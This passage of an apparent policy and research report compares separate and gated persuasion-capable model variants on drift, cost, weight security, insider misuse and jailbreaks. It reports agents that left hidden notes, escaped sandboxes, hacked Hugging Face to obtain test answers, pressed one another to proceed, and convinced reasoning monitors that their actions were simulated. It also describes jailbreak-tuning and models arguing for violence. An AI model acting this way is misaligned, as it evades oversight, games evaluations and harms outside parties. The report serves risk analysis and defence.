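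Published work doesn't seem to show how quickly such results go out of date. Calendar time is probably a poor guide, since one large post-training run may change a model more than six small fixes do. It makes more sense to tie each result to a particular pair of checkpoints and repeat the test when either changes substantially. The same care applies to the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, whose claim about continued training during use covers only the system that takes part in that training.

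A single gated model largely avoids the knowledge problem because an update to the shared weights reaches both modes. However, the update may weaken the gate, so the developer still has to test both modes after each release.

### Holding the public mode still

A single model has its own version of drift, because training the private mode can change the public one. The tiered models designed by El Feghali and colleagues limit this with the KL penalty mentioned earlier, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let p<sub>0</sub>(y | x) be the probability that the public mode gave to next token y after text x before private training, and let p(y | x) be the probability it gives now. The penalty is

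KL = average over public texts x of Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>0</sub>(y | x) · ln[p<sub>0</sub>(y | x) / p(y | x)].

The penalty is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and their probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%. The penalty is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats, the same unit used for the model's prediction error, or loss. The researchers tried several values of β, the weight on this penalty. Lower values let the private mode learn more but also let public behaviour drift further.

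The strongest result comes from a model with 180 million parameters and three private levels. The researchers trained the levels one after another on German, Turkish and Spanish, using 2 billion tokens of each. The loss on public text changed by less than 0.005 nats over all three stages, which is under 2% of the roughly 0.34-nat difference in loss between their 180-million and 650-million-parameter models. A second penalty protected each earlier language while the model learned the next.

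The penalty only partly explains the public mode's stability, because pre-training had already made that mode rely on weights that private training doesn't change. A version that used less compute, with public text mixed into the private training instead of the penalty, kept the public mode nearly as stable with one private level but was less reliable with several.

An average over public text can also hide a change that matters. If the loss rose by 0.5 nats on 1% of the text and stayed the same elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.005 nats. Political arguments could easily make up that 1%. A developer that wants to protect against leaked persuasion should measure the penalty on conversations about contested questions as well as on general web text.

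With separate weights, private training can't change the public model, so the public model doesn't need a KL penalty to keep it near its old behaviour. The developer could instead apply the penalty to the persuader, to keep it close to the public model on ordinary questions while it learns to argue. Results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest caution. Riché and colleagues compared methods for learning a wanted trait without an unwanted one, and a KL penalty did worst overall. Feng and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer of hidden biases when the training data came from biased selection. A KL penalty therefore doesn't protect a public model if the persuader helped choose its training data.

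### Which design suffers more

Leakage within a model mainly affects the single gated model. It is worst with role prompts and passwords, because the same weights learn both modes and ordinary language can trigger the strong persuasion mode. Private experts and tiered keys leak less because persuasion training changes only some of the weights. Models with separate weights drift more. Traits can also leak between them through training data, but the developer can prevent most of this by controlling which model's outputs go into the data. The developer has no comparable control over how far a trait spreads inside one network. Leakage is therefore the stronger argument for separate models, and drift is the stronger argument against them.

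Rebuilding both variants from the same updated base at each major release would remove most of the drift. The developer would make the public model from that base and repeat the persuasion training on a copy. Both variants would then have the same knowledge cutoff and most of the same habits, so a difference between them would be easier to trace to the persuasion training. The developer would still have to test both, because the same training can have different effects on a new base. If the extra persuasive strength is in an adapter, only the adapter has to be retrained.

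Re-derivation doesn't solve leakage, and could make it worse by restoring the shared base that helps subliminal learning. Letting the models drift apart is not a good defence either, because when Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints from different stages of one model's pre-training, later students still learned from earlier teachers. A developer that re-derives its persuader can therefore train it on the public model's answers, so that it can criticise them, but should keep the persuader's own arguments out of the public model's training data.

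## What training, serving and testing two variants costs

The designs differ in four costs: initial training, retraining at each release, serving and safety testing. Two variants that differ only in persuasion rarely need separate full training runs, though people who object to separate weights often assume they do. Rebuilding the persuasive variant from each new base model removes most of the drift, but the developer has to pay for the extra training and testing every time.

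### Initial training

Roland and colleagues compared ways of producing five versions of a model, one with no restricted subject and four with one each. Training every version from scratch took five times the compute of one ordinary run. Training a single base on general text and then fine-tuning a copy for each subject took about as much in total as one ordinary run, because the restricted text was only 1% as long as the general text.

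Pre-training is the expensive stage, and persuasion post-training comes after it, so the developer can train the persuasion model from a copy of the public model without a second pre-training run. The developer needs a second run only if it wants to filter persuasive text out of the public model's pre-training data.

A secret key can require more computing than branching because the developer has to plan for it during pre-training. If the model trains in its keyed arrangement once every f steps, the extra computing is about 100/f percent. El Feghali and colleagues roughly doubled the computing by doing this at every step, and added about 5% by doing it at every twentieth. The sparser schedule hardly affected how well the keyed arrangement later learned private material. However, the public arrangement of their smaller model needed about 6% more steps to match a standard model. Together, the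 two overheads increase computing by about 11% (1.05 × 1.06).

The other gates start from a finished model. The table gives measured times, in GPU-hours (one specialised chip running for one hour) where the number of chips is known. The hardware differed, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

| Work | Model size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key: initial training, keyed at every step | 650 million parameters | About 670 GPU-hours |
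| Secret key: private training on Spanish | 650 million | About 80 GPU-hours |
| Private experts: all training | 30 billion | About 1.2 hours |
| Rank gating: one-time preparation | 1.7 billion | 23 GPU-hours |
| Rank gating: everything else, mostly searching for settings | 1.7 billion | About 22 GPU-hours |

The private experts took little compute to train because Huang and Singh trained only 151 million parameters on 16 million tokens. With rank gating, Vanagas and colleagues have to repeat only the search when they add a new class of user, but for persuasion that search would need tens of thousands of people.

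### What persuasion training adds

Hackenburg and colleagues needed 56,283 human conversations, averaging nine minutes each, to build their reward model. If each conversation took 20 minutes with its surveys and participants earned £10 an hour (both figures are invented), the data would cost about £190,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models, and a well-funded thief could also afford it.

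The cost of using the reward model grows with the number of conversations. With 12 candidates at each of seven turns, the persuader writes 84 replies to send seven, and the reward model scores all 84. With 20 candidates, the persuader writes 140. This added only about 0.6 points to frontier models, so it is poor value for routine debates. Reinforcement learning could build the improvement into the persuader's weights, so the developer would pay for it once per training run instead of in every conversation. However, anyone who stole those weights would also get the improvement.

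Debate training is slower than ordinary training with an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues had to quarter the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to keep the two players stable. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic. Debate took more steps to reach its best accuracy, but Kenton and colleagues don't report how many more, and the two changes don't simply multiply into an eightfold delay. The baseline also used eight judge verdicts per answer, so the verdicts added no computation relative to it.

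Separate weights for the two players would double the memory needed, but adapters might avoid most of that increase. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained an adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte chip, which is too small to hold the model's weights at the usual 16-bit precision. They did this by training the adapter directly on top of the compressed 8-bit weights that the model also uses to generate answers. A solver and a critic could in principle be two adapters on one such base, but Tran and Yu didn't train debaters.

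### Retraining at each release

With separate weights, the developer only has to repeat the persuasion training at each release. The same is probably true of private experts and adapters, since they were trained to work with the old base. A new pre-trained base affects the secret key most, because the developer has to incur the 11% overhead again.

The developer can reuse the human data after replacing the persuader, because the reward model trained on that data can also score replies from a new base model. The developer should still check the reward model against fresh conversations, because the new model may write persuasive replies unlike any in the old data.

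### Serving

The designs need very different amounts of storage. For a model with 100 billion parameters, El Feghali and colleagues give a size of about 266 KiB for the key and 1.9 GiB for a comparable adapter. A second full checkpoint would take about 186 GiB at two bytes per parameter. Disk space is cheap, so these differences matter mainly when the weights have to be in a chip's memory.

Adapters save a lot of memory when there are many variants. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) compares storing N full models with storing one base model and N small adapters. In an example from *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), each adapter takes 2 GB, about 1% of the model's size, so 500 adapters take 1 TB, while 500 full copies would take about 100 TB. With only a public model and a persuader, the saving is less than one full copy of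 the model.

Adapters also slow the model down. Tran and Yu measured the delay that one adapter added to an 8-billion-parameter model answering a single request with widely used serving software:

| Precision of the base model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16% |
| 8-bit | 26% |
| 4-bit | 43% |

The relative delay grows because compressing the base model speeds up its calculations but not the adapter's. Their software runs much of the adapter's work at the same time as the base model's, which cut the time per token by up to 24% compared with the fastest existing set-up they tested.

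Merging the adapter into the base model removes the delay but creates a separate model, whose requests can't be processed in the same batch as the public model's. That is acceptable for a developer with one internal persuader, because the persuader's debates run on internal servers anyway, but not for a public service with thousands of adapters. The developer should merge at 16-bit precision, since rounding to a coarser format can erase a small adapter's changes.

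El Feghali and colleagues object that separate variants waste hardware because servers are most efficient when all requests share the same weights and memory. This objection is strong against dozens of rarely used variants but weaker against two. One copy of a 100-billion-parameter persuader at 16-bit precision needs at least three 80-gigabyte chips. If debates keep those chips busy, a gated model would need about as much hardware to run the same debates. Separation therefore wastes hardware mainly when the chips sit idle. That waste could be large if staff run debates for only an hour a day and nothing else uses the chips.

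### Testing each variant

Testing can take more compute than training. Huang and Singh expected their main benchmark comparison to take 7.2 GPU-hours, several times as long as training the private experts, even after they cut it from 320 tasks to 200 to stay under a limit of eight GPU-hours. They estimated that the smallest gain the comparison could reliably detect was 18.2 percentage points, which is far too coarse for persuasion, where differences of one to four points matter.

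Participants' wages are a manageable cost in a persuasion test. By the earlier formula, detecting a one-point difference takes about 6,300 people per group. A trial with three groups (control, public model and persuader) would need about 18,900 people and cost roughly £63,000 at the rates assumed above. Separate models and a gated model both require all three groups, because a gated model has two modes to test.

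A password gate needs further tests. Checking whether one suspicious prompt partly unlocks the model takes another group of about 510 people, so testing 50 prompts would cost about £85,000. A trusted flag is cheaper to check because engineers can test the server software directly. Under either design, the developer also has to test the public service for ordinary jailbreaks.

### What rules and company frameworks require

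The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. The definition covers persuasion aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Testers must try as hard to draw out an ability as realistic attackers would. For a gated model, that means trying to open the gate as well as testing the public mode.

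A second checkpoint doesn't automatically add a second set of duties, because European Commission guidelines from the same year treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A persuasion model branched from the public one would therefore usually share its legal status, while one with its own pre-training run might not. But the Code also requires signatories to update their risk report when further post-training materially changes a model's abilities, as successful persuasion training could.

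Keeping the persuader internal may not exempt it either. The AI Act's introductory text exempts a company's own model from these duties only if its use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A persuader used only for research might qualify, but one used to train or check the public chatbot would have a weaker case because the product depends on it.

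A developer's testing costs depend partly on which risks it chooses to track, and companies have differed on whether persuasion needs its own threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

### A year with four releases

This example compares separate weights with two kinds of gated model. All the amounts are invented, apart from the 11% overhead for the secret key:

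- The developer pre-trains one new base for $100 million and makes four releases from it during the year.
- Each release needs $10 million of ordinary post-training and $2 million of persuasion training. With separate weights, the persuader starts as a copy of the finished public model.
- Serving the public costs $200 million and running internal debates costs $4 million. A separate persuader adds $1 million of idle chips.
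- Each release needs $3 million of tests for each variant or mode, and a gate needs another $1 million.

| Yearly cost ($ million) | Separate weights | Private experts and a trusted flag | Secret key, used at every twentieth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100 | 100 | 111 |
| Ordinary post-training | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Persuasion training | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Serving | 205 | 204 | 204 |
| Testing | 24 | 28 | 28 |
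| Total | 377 | 380 | 391 |

The $3 million gap between the first two designs means little because it is the assumed cost of testing the gate minus the assumed cost of idle chips. Even the secret key costs only about 4% more than separate weights. Differences this small are a poor reason to accept a design that is more exposed to theft or jailbreaks.

Poor choices within a design cost much more. Training the model in its keyed arrangement at every step would raise the secret-key total to about $492 million. Giving the persuader its own base and its own ordinary post-training would bring the cost of separate weights to $517 million.

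Separate weights would also let the developer rebuild and test the persuader once a year instead of four times. The total would fall to $362 million, but the persuader would drift from the public model between rebuilds. With a gated model, the developer can't skip those tests, because every update can change both modes.

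## What theft, internal incidents and jailbreaks of deployed models show

If two designs cost about the same, the choice should depend on how exposed each is to theft, leaks and misuse. The public record of such incidents is too thin to estimate probabilities, but it shows which failures happen in practice. Most of it concerns hacking and weapons, so it applies only partly to persuasion.

### How well developers guard their weights

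In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | 2 |
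| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for a gap in protection against another. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

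Two years later, leading AI companies were at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy essay, which would leave their weights exposed to states. The essay credits Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting how much data can leave its network. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. But AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety commitments, points out that the framework recommends SL4 only once people have almost no part in AI research, and says the plan lacks the details that would make it credible.

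Plans like these tie security to a list of dangerous abilities, so a model gets extra protection for being highly persuasive only if persuasion is on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025.

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counted no confirmed thefts, probably because a leak is different from a break-in.

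The best-documented breach of 2026 let outsiders use a restricted model but did not give them a copy. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited group of organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group on a private Discord channel got in on the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from a training start-up called Mercor. The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems.

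If the model had been an internal persuader, these people would have been able to use it at full strength without stealing anything. The earlier expected-harm formula has no term for this under separate weights because it assumes that outsiders can't query the internal model, an assumption that gets weaker as more contractors get accounts.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on a public service's replies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes attacks that use millions of queries.

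On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US AI models. The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and spread their requests across different accounts and platforms. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* explains that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to companies using it on an industrial scale to extract restricted abilities and train competing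 models.

In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillers, who train copies on a model's replies, can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can strip out the safeguards. The Washington Examiner covered the memo under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), and RAND also lists distillation among the ways to take a model. But for a persuader, the difference between distillation and theft of the weights matters a great deal. A thief who takes a gated model's weights gets the strong mode too. A distiller gets only the replies that the service sends, so if the gate holds, the distiller learns only from the public mode. If the persuader is a separate model, a distiller can't learn from it unless someone provides access, as happened with Mythos Preview through the contractor's account.

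If a distiller did get access, the company might not notice. The imitation training by Hackenburg and colleagues used fewer than 10,000 conversations, far fewer than the millions of interactions in the advisory. But that training hardly made the models more persuasive, so copying a persuader's conversations may be a poor way to copy its skill. A distiller whose own model was much weaker might gain more.

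Neither design stops anyone from distilling the public model's ordinary persuasiveness, which is already considerable.

### Whether internal models get better protection

The earlier comparison of theft risks assumed that an internal file is harder to steal than a public one. Developers can make it harder, but there is little sign that they do so by default.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies don't match their security to the risk of their internal models, which include versions without safeguards and versions trained to maximise a dangerous ability. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls internal systems a prime target for theft and says current defences are probably insufficient. These are outside judgements, not audits, and companies don't publish the details needed to check them.

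Research models may also move around more than finished products. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Such copies are a particular risk for a persuasive model that researchers keep fine-tuning and testing.

OpenAI's safety framework requires extra security for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, the "Critical" level in a risk category it tracks, whether or not the company releases the model. A highly persuasive model wouldn't qualify on persuasion alone, because OpenAI no longer tracks that risk.

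*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that internal variants of public models may never go through the evaluations that would trigger stronger security. A persuasion model branched from the public chatbot is such a variant, so the company might not test it. The essay proposes that companies list all their internal models, screen each one, and protect the riskier ones at least well enough to stop the state-level attackers that SL4 covers.

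A developer has to secure its internal persuader to lower the chance of theft, because keeping the model unreleased doesn't lower it automatically. OpenAI encrypted one of its research models and restricted researchers' access to it only after the model had broken into another company.

### What happened in July 2026

That break-in was one of several that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In each, a model reached external systems during a test of its hacking ability, while running without some of the public service's safeguards.

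The model mainly responsible at OpenAI was one the company never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1. OpenAI ran many separate copies of it as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments, most of them alone. During training in May, they began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service, and then found a way through it to the internet.

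OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the response in July didn't learn how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get out. From 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July.

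The agents sought the answers because they were stuck on the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among those 198.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left out its usual filters to measure their full ability. A developer would have the same reason to run a persuader without restrictions. Later tests showed that with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation could fall by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

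Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth while collecting transcripts for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. In all four incidents, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

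| Model | What it did | What it did when the systems seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
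| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models. After a fuller analysis, it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most replays.

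"Internal-only" therefore describes who may use a model and doesn't guarantee that the model's actions stay inside the company. The incidents also don't favour either design on containment, because the failures were in the environment around the weights. Internal Model 1 was a separate checkpoint that the public never had. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face breach, and Claude Opus 4.7 were products running with some safeguards off, much like a gated model with its gate open.

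A debate persuader should be easier to contain than a hacking agent because it needs no internet connection, and it needs tools for running code only if the debaters have to test a program. But it can still influence whoever reads what it writes, including other AI systems, and both companies found examples of this.

One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the same notes and refused to join in. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated. A model trained to win over an AI judge might be even better at winning over an AI monitor, so a developer should not rely only on a monitor that reads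 the persuader's own account. Anthropic's newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably, but they may not help against a persuader whose only action is to write a paragraph.

Separation does help once something has gone wrong. OpenAI could deactivate Internal Model 1 without taking ChatGPT offline. A developer with a single gated model could switch off the strong mode, which would be enough if the fault lay only in that mode. If the fault lay in the shared weights, the developer would have to withdraw its product or keep running a model it no longer trusted.

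### Misuse by insiders

An insider could paste the persuader's replies into a messaging app and argue with a real person, who would not know that an AI was writing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes misuse by people with privileged access as one of the biggest worries about internal models. Its example is "helpful-only" models, which companies train without the usual refusals and use for testing.

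Some defences against theft of the weights do nothing to stop people from misusing the model to persuade. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This is a good way to stop someone from taking hundreds of gigabytes, but it wouldn't block a persuasive conversation, which is only a few pages of text.

The standard responses are logging and shared approval. RAND recommends logging all sensitive interactions from SL2. At SL3 it adds approval by more than one person, automatic detection of unusual activity and a programme for spotting insider threats. Shared approval works for rare events, such as copying the weights, but works poorly for debate, because a company that uses debate to check its models might run thousands in a day and nobody could approve each one. Staff could instead approve a project, with a limit on the number of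 debates and a list of topics.

Logs help only if someone can recognise misuse in them, and the text of an argument may not be enough to reveal it. An argument for a tax can look the same whether it was written for a debate judge or a voter. The setting is more informative, because a real debate has an opponent, a judge and a verdict. The developer could therefore flag any logged session in which the persuader argued alone. Researchers who study one-sided persuasion would need an exception, which an insider might try to use.

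OpenAI's experience in June also shows that an alert achieves little if the people who receive it let the work continue. The company has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

None of this works well against the company's leaders, who can approve their own projects and decide who reads the logs. The main proposed remedy is reporting to outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular reports on the risks of internal models and treats insiders as one of two main sources of threat. A developer would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The information about insiders would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

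Current law requires much less. In California, the largest developers must report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But according to Transformer, the reports are private and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices in them. A company could therefore comply without mentioning an internal persuasion model.

### Asking a public model to persuade

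Jailbreaks matter less for persuasion if the public model will argue for a harmful position when asked. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (August 2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested how often models do this. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval uses three AI models. The first is told to persuade a user of a claim, the second plays the user, and the third reads the conversation and judges whether the first was trying to persuade.

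The test covers 600 topics in six categories:

- harmless facts, such as that light travels faster than sound
- harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie
- controversial views, such as that vaccines should be a personal choice
- conspiracy theories
- attempts to undermine control, such as asking the user for full access to a computer system
- plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping people for ransom

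Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and many also tried on the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a user should join ISIS, and GPT-4o-mini argued that a user should attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. The Claude models and a small Llama model refused to persuade on some of the controversial topics and conspiracies. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.

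Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm, and tried to persuade on the rest. Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned it on harmful examples, an attack called jailbreak-tuning, and it almost never refused. The attack requires permission to fine-tune the model, which is more access than an ordinary user has but much less than having a copy of the weights. A developer that sells fine-tuning has to guard against this attack separately.

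Kowal and colleagues told Google about the most extreme cases, and Google began work on them. In the next version of Gemini 2.5 that the researchers tested, willingness to persuade on extreme topics was more than 50 percentage points lower. So a developer can quickly improve refusals when the topic itself is the problem.

The test measures whether a model is willing to persuade, not whether it succeeds, partly because Kowal and colleagues considered it unethical to find out whether a model can talk real people into terrorism. The results therefore don't show how persuasive the arguments were, or whether a jailbroken model argues better than a normal one. A jailbreak that only stops a model from refusing lets the attacker use the model's ordinary persuasive ability on one more topic. To reach a stronger, locked mode, the attacker has to get past the gate, which takes a different attack with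 its own success rate.

Jailbreak rates from tests on weapons or hacking are a poor guide to persuasion, because the attacker in those tests wants something that the model normally withholds. Someone who wants a persuasive case for or against a tax can just ask for it.

This also limits filters, which work best when a forbidden answer has recognisable content, such as the steps for making a weapon. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its newer models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A filter could similarly block arguments for joining ISIS, because the topic makes them recognisable.

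A filter for persuasive strength would have much less evidence to work with. Suppose two replies argue for a higher minimum wage, and one would move the average reader by 6 points and the other by 13. Both are legal, polite and on an ordinary subject. The stronger one probably contains more facts, but good answers to homework questions also contain many facts, and an attacker could get around a limit on factual claims by asking for a few at a time. A filter might do better by looking at how people use the service, for example by flagging an account that holds the same political conversation with hundreds of people. That would catch a campaign, but a single user who argues with a few colleagues would look normal.

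### Restricted variants in practice

Developers already keep and sell restricted variants for other abilities. In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to be better at cybersecurity work and to refuse less of it. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed three weeks later, trained mainly to refuse less rather than to be much more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes both models, which OpenAI offers to defenders it has vetted.

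These are separate weights branched from a public model, and a developer would probably make a persuader the same way. The three-week gap suggests that a company can rebuild a variant on a new base model quickly enough to limit drift. The two releases also show that "restricted variant" can mean two different things. A persuader built like GPT-5.5-Cyber would be more willing to argue but hardly any stronger. Debate researchers would gain little from it, because public models already argue willingly.

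Although cyber variants exist, the public version of GPT-5.4 is still good at hacking, and OpenAI relies on refusals and filters to control how people use it. Without equally good filters for persuasion, a developer would rely more on the public model being less persuasive. Vetting customers may also be harder. A security team can show that it defends a network, but the obvious customers for a persuasive model are advertisers and political campaigns, and a campaign's ordinary work is close to the misuse the developer wants to prevent.

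Anthropic keeps at least one stronger model to itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plan to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's own risk report, describes Model 2 as an internal-only model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. So a large developer will pay for a model that earns nothing directly from the public. But Model 2 is stronger in general, so it provides no evidence that a company can make a model stronger at persuasion while its public model stays weaker at it.

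Anthropic also has the clearest case of a model running without safeguards for some people while others used it with them. Since May 2025, it has released models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and chat with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of whom couldn't screen out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

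Tests of a trusted flag can miss this sort of failure. The company's own systems had given the contractors authorised access, so none of them had to type a clever prompt or guess a password. Even the gate built by Huang and Singh works only if the server sets the flag correctly. Logging was also off, so the company would have had trouble finding out afterwards what people had done. A developer that gates a persuader should use separate switches for the gate and the logs, so that one mistake can't disable both.

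The case doesn't show how much harm a similar mistake would do with persuasion. A filter that fails on biological weapons can expose information that the contractor couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas a failed persuasion gate gives the contractor a more persuasive model, which harms someone only if the contractor uses it on other people.

However, persuasion makes this kind of mistake more likely. A company can test a hacking model on computers, but it has to test a persuasive model on people, most of whom will be outsiders. Under either design, a precise trial requires letting thousands of strangers talk to the developer's most persuasive model through software that connects the internal model to the outside world.
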